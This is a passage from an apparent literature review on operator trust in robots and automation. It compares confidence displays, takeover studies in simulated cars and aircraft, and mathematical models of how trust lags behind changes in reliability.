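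That delay would be a serious problem in the hallway, where a robot moving at 0.12 metres per second would cover about 5.5 metres in 46 seconds, enough to pass two boxes. Either the robot would have to stop and wait for the assessment, or the operator would get the warning after the mistakes it was supposed to prevent. The interface showed both readings, so the quick check could alert the operator to an unexpected event several seconds before the simulations showed whether it mattered.

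The team demonstrated the system on a real Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory area of 4 by 10 metres. The robot could not steer round obstacles by itself, so it stopped when someone put a cardboard box in its path. The software ran its simulations with the box included and displayed "very bad confidence". The operator took over, drove round the box and handed control back. After the software ran the simulations again, the display changed to "very good confidence", and the operator let the robot continue to the goal.

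This is closer to what a remote operator needs than any report at the start of a task. It also helps operators return to autonomous mode, which those in the corridor were slow to do. In the demonstration, the operator handed control back first and saw the new grade afterwards. The interface also had a button to request an assessment, which could let an operator check the robot's confidence before handing back control.

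But it was a demonstration, not an experiment on operators. The paper's first author operated the robot in all ten runs, and there were no runs without the display for comparison. The robot stopped before the confidence grade changed, so anyone watching the video would already have known that it needed help. Conlon and colleagues did not report takeover times, and they call for full studies with human participants. Israelsen and colleagues cite the paper as a study with human participants that found benefits similar to those in earlier studies, but it contains only the first author's ten runs.

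Less obvious faults would test the display better. When the real robot drove over sandbags that its simulation didn't include, the surprise score averaged 0.60 on a scale where 0 is a complete surprise and 1 is no surprise at all. With an unexpected box in the way, the average was 0.26. For the demonstrations, the team set the robot to reassess when the score fell below 0.05. Scores change from second to second, so sandbags might still have triggered a reassessment at times, but an operator couldn't count on that. A low threshold keeps the robot from stopping to reassess at every bump, but it misses gradual declines, which an operator is least likely to notice on a screen.

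Conlon's project page for *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study that extends this work. In it, 21 people used a live robot that assessed itself before and during an exploration task. The study aimed to find out whether these self-assessments help people balance watching the robot with other work, which is almost exactly the situation in the hallway. Conlon promises more information on the page but gives no results.

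### Suggesting a mode and other kinds of feedback

With all of these displays, the operator has to work out what to do. In *Autonomy mode suggestions for improving human-robot interaction*, Baker and Yanco (2004) took another approach with a search-and-rescue robot, whose interface suggests mode changes. They did this because operators in their earlier studies rarely changed modes, even when it would have improved their performance.

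A suggestion would have helped the participant who didn't know what to do about amber. It also saves a busy operator the step of translating 0.6 into a decision. But the software needs more information to give good advice, which by the cost rule depends on the operator's skill and how busy they are. A confidence display only has to be right about the robot. If a suggestion turns out badly, the operator also can't tell whether the software's estimate was wrong about the robot or about them.

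Baker and Yanco's observation is also a problem for confidence displays. If operators stay in one mode out of habit or because switching is a nuisance, better information about the robot may not get them to switch. Participants in the corridor experiment who had a display did switch more, but the team had made them choose a mode at the start of every run. Baker and Yanco describe a method for making suggestions, and their summary reports no measured effect on switching or takeover time.

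In their 2018 paper on feedback methods, Agrawal and Yanco measured only trust and workload. These measures can help show how a display changes operators' opinion of the robot and how much effort it demands of them, but not whether they took over at the right moment.

### Takeovers in simulated cars and aircraft

Driving simulators make takeovers much easier to time, because the experimenter knows when the automation can no longer handle the situation and the software records when the driver brakes or turns the wheel.

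In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers supervise a simulated self-driving car in snow. Only one of two groups saw a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself. On average, drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road.

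People with the display watched the road less than the other group but still reacted faster, which suggests that they used the display to decide when to pay attention. If it had only made them nervous, they should have reacted faster because they watched the road more. Together, these two results are the best evidence in this section that a live display can work as intended. People with the display also trusted the car less than the other group did.

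Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. The drivers also had other tasks to do. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the number of seconds before the car would hit something if nothing changed. A longer time usually means that the driver acted earlier, but harder braking can also preserve the margin, so the measure reflects safety more directly than reaction speed. Drivers with the symbol also trusted the automation more, the opposite of what Helldin's team found.

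Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, used an animated heartbeat and a number to show drivers how uncertain the car was while they did a visual search task. Drivers with the display took over more safely and adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, but their workload was significantly higher and they did worse on the search task. Workload also rose in the corridor, and accuracy fell with the health bar. Each study is open to objections, but all three displays, in different settings, seem to have drawn attention away from something else, so the effect is probably real.

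In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make things worse. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence change as they flew. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. The pilots who saw the aid's confidence change had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

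The study didn't test whether displays speed up takeovers, because no pilot took over from an autopilot. It is still relevant to how remote operators notice and reverse decisions that have turned out badly, such as taking over for no good reason or handing back control too early. The comparison is also unusually fair to the pilots without the display, because they had a truthful summary of the aid's reliability. The improvement came from knowing when the aid was weak, in addition to how often it was weak.

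### From the driver's seat to a remote robot

A driver inside a car can feel it drift or brake even while looking at a phone, and can see the hazard when they look up. Feng and colleagues point out that a remote operator's awareness of the surroundings depends entirely on what the robot sends back. A display could therefore be more useful to the remote operator, who has fewer other clues. But it could also be less effective, because an operator who sees a warning still has to work out what is happening from a narrow camera picture before steering.

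The gain in seconds doesn't transfer directly from cars to robots either. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes over one second earlier has an extra 30 metres to stop. The hallway robot covers 12 centimetres in that time, and the usual danger is that its operator never looks at the label. For a slow robot, the share of failures that operators catch before the robot has gone wrong matters more than average reaction time. A fast robot on a delayed link is more like the car, except that the warning, the picture and the operator's command all arrive late.

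Drivers in an emergency also have a good default response, since braking is usually safe and everyone has practised it. Taking over a robot can itself be dangerous. In interviews for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 search-and-rescue missions, an operator recalled that the team had sometimes taken over because they lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy, and had rolled robots over and damaged hardware as a result. The operator concluded that people should trust the autonomy more. A display that prompted faster takeovers might have led to more damage, unless it also made the team more willing to leave a robot alone when its displayed confidence was high.

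Emergency takeover trials also leave out most of what makes control allocation difficult. The important part of the trial ends once the driver avoids the crash, but a remote operator must then decide whether the robot has recovered, hand control back, and may have to repeat the process minutes later with less patience. A display that triggers the first takeover very well could still perform badly over a whole shift if it caused needless takeovers.

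Differences between operators are another reason for caution. In Ramesh's study, novices said they responded to the colours of the health bar more than experienced operators did. The experienced operators wanted more information before switching. Feng and colleagues likewise describe novices as relying heavily on explicit feedback and driving more cautiously when uncertain. Nearly all participants in driving studies know how to drive, but someone operating a robot for the first time may have little basis for disregarding a red bar.

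Operators of remote robots can probably use a changing signal to decide when to look and when to act, as drivers did while busy with other tasks. In the remote-robot studies, the division between autonomous and manual control shifted in the expected direction. Measuring the size of the effect and the number of seconds it saves would require an experiment with a remote robot.

The table compares the studies on the points that matter for takeovers, with the 2013 corridor experiment included for reference.

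| Study | What people saw | Timed takeovers? | Faster? | Appropriate, or merely more frequent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, corridor robot | Scripted face or symbol | No latency among the reported differences | Unknown | More switches and fewer wrong turns, but the groups differed in age |
| Ramesh and colleagues, simulated robot | Health bar | No | Unknown | More steering mainly when the bar was low; no check that the bar was right |
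| Conlon and colleagues, grid world | Report before the task | No | Unknown | Followed the report, apparently even when it was random; fewer failures, more aborts |
| Conlon and colleagues, real robot | Updated report during the task | No | No comparison | Appropriate in ten demonstrations by the first author |
| Baker and Yanco, rescue robot | Suggested mode | No result reported | Unknown | Unknown |
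| Helldin and colleagues, simulated car | Continuous display of the car's ability | Yes | Yes | Faster when a takeover was needed, with less time spent watching the road |
| Beller and colleagues, simulated car | Uncertainty symbol | Through time to collision | Longer safety margin | Better response to real failures |
| Kunze and colleagues, simulated car | Heartbeat and number | Measured how well drivers took over | Safer takeovers | Better in critical situations, at a higher workload |
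| McGuirl and Sarter, flight simulator | Changing confidence in an icing aid | No, pilots chose a response to ice | Does not apply | Fewer stalls and more reversals of responses that weren't working |

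## The delay between a change in reliability and a change in trust

When a robot starts to misread labels, its operator's trust takes time to fall, and the operator may then take more time to change mode. Trust lag is the time between a change in the robot's reliability and the matching change in trust. Switching lag is the time between the change in trust and the matching change of mode. Moray and Inagaki called switching lag "inertia", but Desai and colleagues used that word for the slowness of trust itself, as did Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues in *Human Autonomy Teaming*.

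### Both delays on one timeline

In a hypothetical run on the hallway course, the robot becomes unreliable halfway between two boxes and then goes wrong at every box, which it reaches about every 22 seconds. The matching change in trust occurs when the operator's trust in the robot drops below their self-confidence, which gives them a reason to steer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot becomes unreliable |
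| 11 s | It makes its first wrong turn |
| 15 s | The operator notices that the label and the robot's direction don't match |
| 34 s | Second wrong turn |
| 56 s | Third wrong turn |
| 60 s | The operator's trust drops below their self-confidence |
| 75 s | The operator takes over |

The trust lag was 60 seconds. For the first 11 seconds, the operator could see no sign of the change in reliability. For the next 4, they hadn't noticed the robot's mistake, and for the remaining 45, they knew about it but still trusted the robot more than themselves. The switching lag was 15 seconds measured from the change in trust, or 75 seconds measured from the change in reliability.

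An operator could also take over at 15 seconds, after seeing the first mistake, and only begin to trust the robot less at 60 seconds. A quick switch to manual control after reliability drops therefore doesn't show that trust changed quickly.

The 2012 corridor experiment measured the time from a change in reliability to a change of mode, which includes both the delay before trust changed and the delay before operators acted on it. Operators took longer to return to the autonomous mode than to leave it, but they may have been slow to trust the robot again, or they may have trusted it and kept steering anyway.

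One possible reason operators switch modes late is that a preference for the other mode has to build up before they act on it. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues describe a model of this kind that Gao and Lee applied to operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operator's preference drifts up and down as they take in information, and they change mode when it crosses a threshold. The smaller the advantage of manual control, the more slowly the preference reaches that threshold and the later the operator switches.

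### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Most work on trust over time starts from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose a little while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

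Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form,

$$T_t = \varphi\,T_{t-1} + a\,P_t - b\,F_t$$

where $T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, $P_t$ is the plant's output, and $F_t$ is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't. The number $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous level of trust carries over.

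Suppose, as an invented example, that $\varphi$ is 0.7 and a fault takes 2 points off trust. After a single fault, trust is 2 points lower than it would otherwise have been, then 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 points lower after the next three trials. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 2 points after the first trial to 3.4 after the second and 4.4 after the third, and approaches 6.7. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports this kind of pattern, with both brief and continuous faults affecting trust over several trials.

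The model uses one rate, $\varphi$, for both losing and regaining trust, so after a long fault trust would recover as gradually as it fell. Yet after the single fault in this example, trust falls in one trial and takes several to return. A sharp drop and a slow return after a brief fault are therefore not enough to show that people lose trust faster than they regain it.

### Closing a fixed share of the gap

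A simpler rule makes the lag easier to calculate. At each observation, the operator compares their trust $T$ with the robot's current reliability $R$ and closes a fixed share $k$ of the gap:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} + k\,(R - T_{\text{old}})$$

This is close to Lee and Moray's model, with $k$ equal to $1 - \varphi$. Suppose the robot's reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The operator's trust starts at 0.9 and moves 30% of the remaining way to the new reliability at each prompt, every 25 seconds. The robot moves at 0.12 metres per second.

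| Prompts since the drop | Time | Distance | Share of gap closed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0 m | 0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 25 s | 3 m | 30% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 50 s | 6 m | 51% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 75 s | 9 m | 66% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 100 s | 12 m | 76% | 0.37 |
| 7 | 175 s | 21 m | 92% | 0.26 |

Half of the gap closes after about two prompts, or 50 seconds. By then the robot has travelled 6 metres and passed about two boxes. The scripted drops in reliability lasted roughly 20 metres, so this operator's trust would fall to the right level at about the time the robot recovered, and would then be too low.

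The operator can take over sooner than that. Trust falls below a self-confidence of 0.8 by the first prompt, below 0.6 by the second, and below 0.4 by the fourth. Two operators who update their trust at the same speed can therefore have reason to take over 75 seconds apart.

Trust also lags when reliability recovers. If the robot recovers after the seventh prompt and the operator still closes 30% of the gap at each prompt, trust passes 0.6 again after three prompts, or 75 seconds. If the operator closes only 10% at each prompt as trust rises, it takes eight prompts, or 200 seconds. After a drop in the middle of a run, the course would end before the slower operator had reason to hand control back to the robot.

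If trust closed a larger share of the gap between it and the robot's latest result, the lag would be shorter, but the operator would overreact to isolated mistakes. With each success scored 1 and each failure 0, a share of 30% lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.63 after one error. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.8 would then take over from a robot that was working normally.

### Bayesian models

In recent Bayesian models, the operator treats each success or failure as evidence about the robot. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two running totals. One total, $\alpha$, grows by $w^s$ with each success, and the other, $\beta$, grows by $w^f$ with each failure. Predicted trust is

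$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The starting totals represent what the person believed before using the robot. Suppose they are 9 and 1, so trust is 0.90, and each success adds 1 to the first total while each failure adds 2 to the second. Three failures in a row reduce trust to 0.75, 0.64 and 0.56. If the totals are 90 and 10, trust also starts at 0.90, but the same failures reduce it only to 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85. The person with more experience has a longer trust lag because each failure is a smaller part of what they have seen. In this model, early failures would also reduce trust more than late ones, which is the direction Desai and colleagues found in the corridor.

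If the robot's reliability $r$ stays constant, trust settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1 - r)\,w^f}$$

With a reliability of 0.9 and the weights above, trust settles at 0.82. This operator will trust the robot slightly too little however long they work with it, so the error isn't a lag.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones and looked for threats in the images, with automated threat detection that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received the first ten reports and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Xu and Dudek's model, OPTIMo. OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it partly from the operator's interventions, which on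 a teleoperated robot would be the takeovers. Guo and Yang had to leave out the interventions, so the comparison is a little unfair to OPTIMo.

The model predicted trust well for most participants. But some people's trust rose and fell far more than it predicted, and four almost always reported very low trust, so the idea of a trust lag hardly applies to them.

The model's largest weakness for this subject is that it assumes constant reliability, as Guo and Yang acknowledge. An operator who followed it would give a success from ten minutes ago the same weight as one from ten seconds ago. This works reasonably well for learning how good a robot is in general, but poorly for noticing that it has just got worse. Under the fixed-share rule, older observations count for less, so the operator's trust can still change after long experience.

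Operators can also learn about a robot's reliability from teammates. *TIP* (2023), which extends the Beta model to teams of several people and robots, updates a person's trust in a robot when a teammate reports how much they trust it. In a search team, an operator starting a shift might hear from the previous operator that the robot has begun misreading labels, and trust it less before seeing it make a mistake. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

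### What a prompt every 25 seconds can show

Suppose the robot makes an obvious mistake 15 seconds before the next trust prompt. One operator loses trust after 2 seconds and another after 14. Both answer "decreased" at the prompt, so their records are identical. For any one operator, the prompts can't distinguish between two lags that end in the same interval between prompts.

A large group would give a better estimate of the lag if the mistakes came at random times relative to the prompts. With a lag of 10 seconds, the first prompt after the mistake would show the loss of trust in 60% of cases, so an experimenter who found 60% could infer an average lag of 10 seconds. This method needs many more drops in reliability than a few dozen people experience in a few runs each.

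The prompts also can't show the 50-second halfway point in the fixed-share example, because they record only the direction of change. The operator in that example would answer "decreased" at every prompt until the steps became too small to notice.

In the trust-slider experiment by Dekarske and colleagues, 65 participants, mostly students, commanded a simulated robot arm on a space station to put coloured blocks on a rack. Each person did ten trials of four blocks. The screen named the "algorithm" in control. Gamma always put the block in the right place, and Echo put it in the wrong place half the time.

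Participants changed their trust rating during 556 of the 2,061 moves, or about 27%. The changes clustered around the moment when the robot put the block down. In the fitted model, participants were about seven times as likely to change their rating at any given moment after the block was on the rack as before, and about ten times as likely on the last block of a trial. They usually reacted within seconds of the end of the job, and whether the robot had succeeded made little difference to the timing.

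They also did most of their rating on the last block of a trial, perhaps because they wanted to see the whole set before judging, or because the next block started too soon for them to rate the earlier ones. A reported change in trust can therefore lag the actual change. In the hallway, where the next box is always 22 seconds away and nothing marks the end of a set, an operator with a slider might not touch it until the U-turn.

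### Whether trust falls faster than it recovers

A common claim is that people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Yang and colleagues provide some of the best data on how trust changes from one trial to the next. Their 75 participants each looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 trials, identifying which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

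| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice, and Yang and colleagues conclude that failures influence trust more than successes do.

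Failures moved trust by more points than successes did. But a person who trusts an aid at 71 out of 100, roughly the average at the end of this experiment, can lose 71 points and gain only 29. Under the fixed-share rule, a failure should move that person's trust about 2.4 times as far as a success, even though the person reacts to both at the same rate. Dividing the changes by the room available gives 5% to 7% for failures and 4% to 7% for successes, so most of the asymmetry could come from where people started.

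Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes in trust, which is some evidence against the fixed-share rule. Under that rule, people with the least reliable aid, whose trust ended at 57, should have gained more from each success than people with the most reliable one, whose trust ended at 82. The experiment may have been too small to detect such an effect.

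These shares are also much smaller than the 30% in the worked example. At 4% to 7% per trial, closing half of a gap takes between 10 and 17 trials. Trials lasted about 13 seconds each for most participants, so this would take two to four minutes, about as long as a whole drop in the corridor. The comparison is loose because an incorrect suggestion about a picture is much less dramatic than a robot turning the wrong way when the operator faces a possible seven-minute penalty.

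Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, found a similar asymmetry with a virtual robot arm. Thirty-two people wearing mixed-reality headsets worked with the arm to unscrew the covers of five electric car batteries. The first battery had no rusty screws and the last had four. The robot removed the rusty screws successfully in one run and failed in another, which ended with a simulated explosion. On a seven-point scale, trust rose from 5.2 to 6.0 in the reliable run and fell from 5.9 to 2.7 in the failing one. Alhaji and colleagues conclude that trust falls about twice as steeply as it builds, even without the explosion.

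The same correction removes the asymmetry here. Between the first and fourth batteries, before the explosion, trust fell by 1.5 of the 4.9 points it could have lost (31%) and rose by 0.6 of the 1.8 points it could have gained (33%).

Both studies mostly compare a fall from high trust with a rise from trust that was already high. Operators need to know whether trust recovers from a low level as fast as it fell, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances* reports one surprisingly fast recovery. The 16 people who met the failing robot first ended that run with an average trust of 2.3, and after one battery with the reliable robot they were back at 4.8. They may have seen the second run as a fresh start. The instructions had also promised that the robot could handle ordinary screws, and that battery had no other kind. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the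 idea that lost trust always returns slowly.

The space-station experiment is consistent with this. When participants moved the slider, they lowered it by an average of 15 points with Echo in control and raised it by an average of 16 with Gamma, so the gains were about as large as the losses. The screen always correctly showed which algorithm was running, much like the scripted display in the corridor. Participants therefore didn't have to work out from the robot's mistakes that it had changed.

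Trust seems to recover more slowly without such a label. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked trust in driving automation from one intersection to the next. Trust dropped drastically when participants saw that the automation wasn't perfect, then recovered gradually over the last three intersections of a drive if nothing else went wrong.

A failure will probably lower an operator's trust in a teleoperated robot by more points than the next success restores, at least while trust is high. It is much less certain that operators are especially reluctant to forgive a robot.

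### When reliability drifts

Reliability can also change gradually, as when dust builds up on a laser scanner. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people identify the dominant colour in a display with the help of automated recommendations over 300 trials. In one group, the recommendations went from 100% reliable to 50%, and trust started high and declined. Trust also declined in another group, where reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased.

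Slow updating can't easily explain the group whose trust fell while the automation improved. If people start out expecting more than 50% reliability, the fixed-share rule predicts that their trust should fall at first, because it is above the true figure, and then rise once reliability has overtaken it. With a share of 5% per trial, trust would then follow about three points behind reliability and finish near 97%. Even with a share of 1%, an operator who started at 80% would finish at about 86%.

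A more likely explanation is that people stopped checking the recommendations. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse the more they work with it*, a blog post hosted by Dalhousie University that appears to describe the same study, says that participants got no direct feedback on the automation's performance. Someone who had decided early that the recommendations were useless had little reason to keep checking them, and without checking could not discover that they had become excellent. People who started at 70% presumably found the automation useful enough to keep checking.

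Unrein and colleagues propose modelling trust as a hysteresis cycle, in which the current level depends on what came before, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. An operator might therefore trust a robot that is 80% reliable today if it used to be perfect, but not if it used to be terrible. A pure lag would produce the same difference, but the difference would disappear if reliability stayed at 80% for long enough. The response to improving automation in Rittenberg's experiment looks more like hysteresis, at least over 300 trials, and could arise simply because operators don't check the automation.

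An operator who has taken over from a robot is in a similar position. While they steer, they can't see how the autonomous mode would perform, so their low opinion of it goes uncorrected.

### Repeated failures

If each failure lowers trust only part of the way, a second and third failure should lower it further. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested repeated failures with a real robot that solved six puzzles alongside each of 54 people. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip it. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times and 36 saw each kind once.

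Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. It changed little after that, with no significant difference between the second and third failures (p = 0.72). Trust also didn't differ significantly between people who saw one kind of failure and people who saw three (p = 0.36). According to the abstract, repeating the same failure did less damage to trust, but the tests don't support this. The only significant difference between the two groups was in how intelligent the robot seemed, and only after the second failure.

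Tabatabaei and colleagues cite earlier work by Nesset and colleagues that also found the sharpest drop after the first failure. One reading is that people revise their opinion in a single step, when they learn that this robot sometimes fails, and learn nothing new from further failures at the same rate. In that case, trust would fall with almost no lag after an unmistakable failure. But the robot completed a puzzle without failing between each pair of failures, and participants didn't rate their trust after those puzzles. Trust could have recovered and fallen again each time without the ratings showing it.

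When reliability drops in the hallway, the robot fails at several boxes in a row. An operator who expects occasional mistakes has to recognise that the failure rate has changed.

### Failing to notice and updating slowly

Trust can change late because the operator missed the change in reliability, or because they saw it and were slow to revise their opinion. These two causes need different remedies but produce similar trust curves. An experimenter could separate them by asking, shortly after a wrong turn, which way the robot had just gone. An operator who answers incorrectly missed the failure. One who answers correctly but reports the same trust as before is updating slowly, or thinks that one mistake isn't worth worrying about.

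They may be right about that. Suppose the robot is unreliable 10% of the time, and that it takes a wrong turn at every box when it is unreliable and at one box in ten when it is working normally. The chance that it has become unreliable is then 53% after one wrong turn and 92% after two in a row. A careful operator would wait for the second wrong turn before changing their mind, which adds about 22 seconds to the trust lag even though the operator has made no mistake.

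Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If reliability falls from 90% to 60%, an operator needs to watch about ten boxes on average before the evidence favours the lower figure by 19 to 1. In the hallway, that takes more than three and a half minutes, which is longer than the scripted drops lasted.

*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment that varied a simulated robot's reliability, and reports that participants judged the robot before they had seen enough to be confident. Unlike someone who fails to notice a change, someone who judges too early may decide that a robot has got worse after two unlucky errors, or that it has recovered after two lucky successes. Their trust would change with very little delay but would often be wrong.

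A display can help most with changes that operators fail to notice. It can warn them before the first wrong turn, when they have nothing else to go on, and it can catch their attention while they are studying a wall. With the invented indicator whose warnings are true half of the time, a warning is worth about as much as one wrong turn. A warning followed by one wrong turn raises the chance that the robot is unreliable to 91%, so the indicator could save the operator a box. (This assumes that the indicator's false alarms are unrelated to the robot's occasional errors in normal driving. If a patch of glare causes both, the warning is worth less.)

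Operators in the 2012 corridor experiment already heard an audio message about every wrong turn, so a display that only repeated those messages would have added little. They heard no message when the robot recovered, so a display could have helped more with the return to autonomous mode.

It is less clear whether a display can help operators who are slow to update their trust. If an operator has seen three wrong turns and still trusts the robot, a red bar gives them no new information. The display might help by showing a cause, such as a dirty scanner, so the operator knows that the mistakes were not bad luck and that more are likely. But operators' trust in the display also lags behind its reliability, so after two false alarms they may be slow to respond to the next few correct warnings.

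A warning can also keep trust from falling at all. In some runs of the second part of the experiment by Alhaji and colleagues, the failing robot said "I cannot" before each rusty screw. Trust among these 16 participants averaged 4.9 at the end of those runs, compared with 3.3 when the robot had failed without saying anything. Part of the rise may have come from participants getting used to the robot's failures, because trust also rose to 4.2 when it wrongly said "I can", although that increase wasn't statistically significant. Operators who hear accurate warnings can reasonably keep trusting a robot that fails, because they know when not to rely on it. If their trust were compared only with the robot's reliability, it would look like a permanent lag in trust.

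## Why switching can change while trust does not

In the corridor experiment, people with a confidence display switched modes more often than people without one, but reported about the same level of trust in the robot. Whether this is surprising depends on how a display affects switching.

A confidence display could affect switching by changing trust. When the reading drops, the operator would trust the robot less and take over because they expect to do better by hand. Alternatively, operators could treat the display as a cue to act. They would learn a rule such as "steer when the face frowns" and follow it without trusting the robot any less, just as a driver stops at a red light without losing trust in the car.

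The cue account fits earlier findings on predictable faults. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results lowers trust more than a large but constant one, and people keep using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A display makes a robot's failures more predictable, so the operator can take manual control when the robot is likely to fail and still trust it as much as before.

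### What each account predicts

| | The display works through trust | The display is a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Trust falls, then the operator switches | The operator switches within seconds of the reading; trust may change later or not at all |
| Differences between operators | Those whose trust falls furthest switch most | Switching is unrelated to changes in trust |
| The display disappears partway through a run | Its effect fades gradually, as trust does | Its effect stops at once |
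| Operators hear beforehand that the robot has an excellent record | They respond less to a low reading | They respond as usual |

The corridor data can't settle the order of events, because operators reported their trust only every 25 seconds.

The accounts also differ less than they seem to, depending on what the trust question means. An operator who believes a low reading must trust the robot less at the next box, but could truthfully say that their trust hasn't changed because they still think the robot is as good overall as before. An experimenter would need to ask both whether the robot will get the next box right and how much the operator trusts it in general. If the answer about the next box follows the display while the general answer stays the same, both accounts are partly right.

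### A mediation test and the sample it needs

The usual statistical check is a mediation test, which splits the display's effect on steering into a part that passes through trust and a part that doesn't. Let $X$ be 1 for people with a display and 0 for people without one. $M$ is their trust while the robot is unreliable, and $Y$ is the share of that period in which they steer. Leaving out constants and random variation, the test fits two equations:

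$$M = aX \qquad\qquad Y = c'X + bM$$

The part of the display's effect on steering that passes through trust is $a \times b$, and the rest is $c'$. Suppose the display raises the share of manual steering from 50% to 70% and lowers trust by half a standard deviation. If each standard deviation of lost trust goes with 10 more percentage points of steering, trust accounts for 5 of the 20 points. The remaining 15 would be the direct effect that the cue account predicts.

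An experiment has to detect both $a$ and $b$ to show that any of the display's effect passes through trust. With two groups of eight, a true difference in trust of half a standard deviation would be statistically significant about 15% of the time. If steering shares typically vary by 25 points between people, trust and steering in the example have a correlation of 0.4, which an experiment with 16 people would detect about 31% of the time. The chance of detecting both is about 5%. It would probably be no higher with eight people who each drove with and without the display. An 80% chance of detecting both requires about 130 people, or nearly 800 if the display lowers trust by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

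In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had participants steer a remote robot arm along a curve while software supplied either most of the movement or little of it. More help from the software raised trust and lowered reported workload, but the team found no clear link between the two. Two measures can therefore respond to the same change without one causing the other to shift. The team calculated that they needed 24 people to detect a single medium-sized effect, even with each person tested under every condition, so 24 people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and workload.

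Failing to find mediation in a small sample is not evidence for the cue account. The corridor result of "no difference in trust" is consistent with a difference of up to 0.8 standard deviations, more than the 0.5 in the example.

Even with a large sample, it would be hard to tell whether trust affects switching, because the experimenter controls who gets a display but not how much each operator trusts the robot. Operators who take over promptly see fewer of the robot's mistakes and may keep trusting it for that reason, which would hide an effect of trust on switching. Giving a random half of the participants a favorable report about the robot beforehand would help, because the experimenter would then be changing trust directly.

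### Trust compared with self-confidence

The best evidence that trust drives the choice of mode comes from simulated process plants. Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed that operators weigh their trust in the automatic controllers against their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. In simplified form, an operator favours the automatic mode when

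$$T - S + B > 0$$

where $T$ is trust, $S$ is self-confidence and $B$ is the person's standing preference for automation (positive) or manual control (negative).

Suppose two operators of the hallway robot both rate their trust in it at 7 out of 10 and have no standing preference. The novice, who started last week, rates their own driving at 5, and the veteran, who has driven such robots for years, rates theirs at 8. Trust minus self-confidence is +2 for the novice, who lets the robot drive, and −1 for the veteran, who steers. When the robot makes a mistake, both lower their trust to 6. The differences become +1 and −2, so neither changes mode. Then the veteran clips two boxes and their self-confidence drops to 5. Their difference is now +1, so they hand control to the robot, though their trust is still 6.

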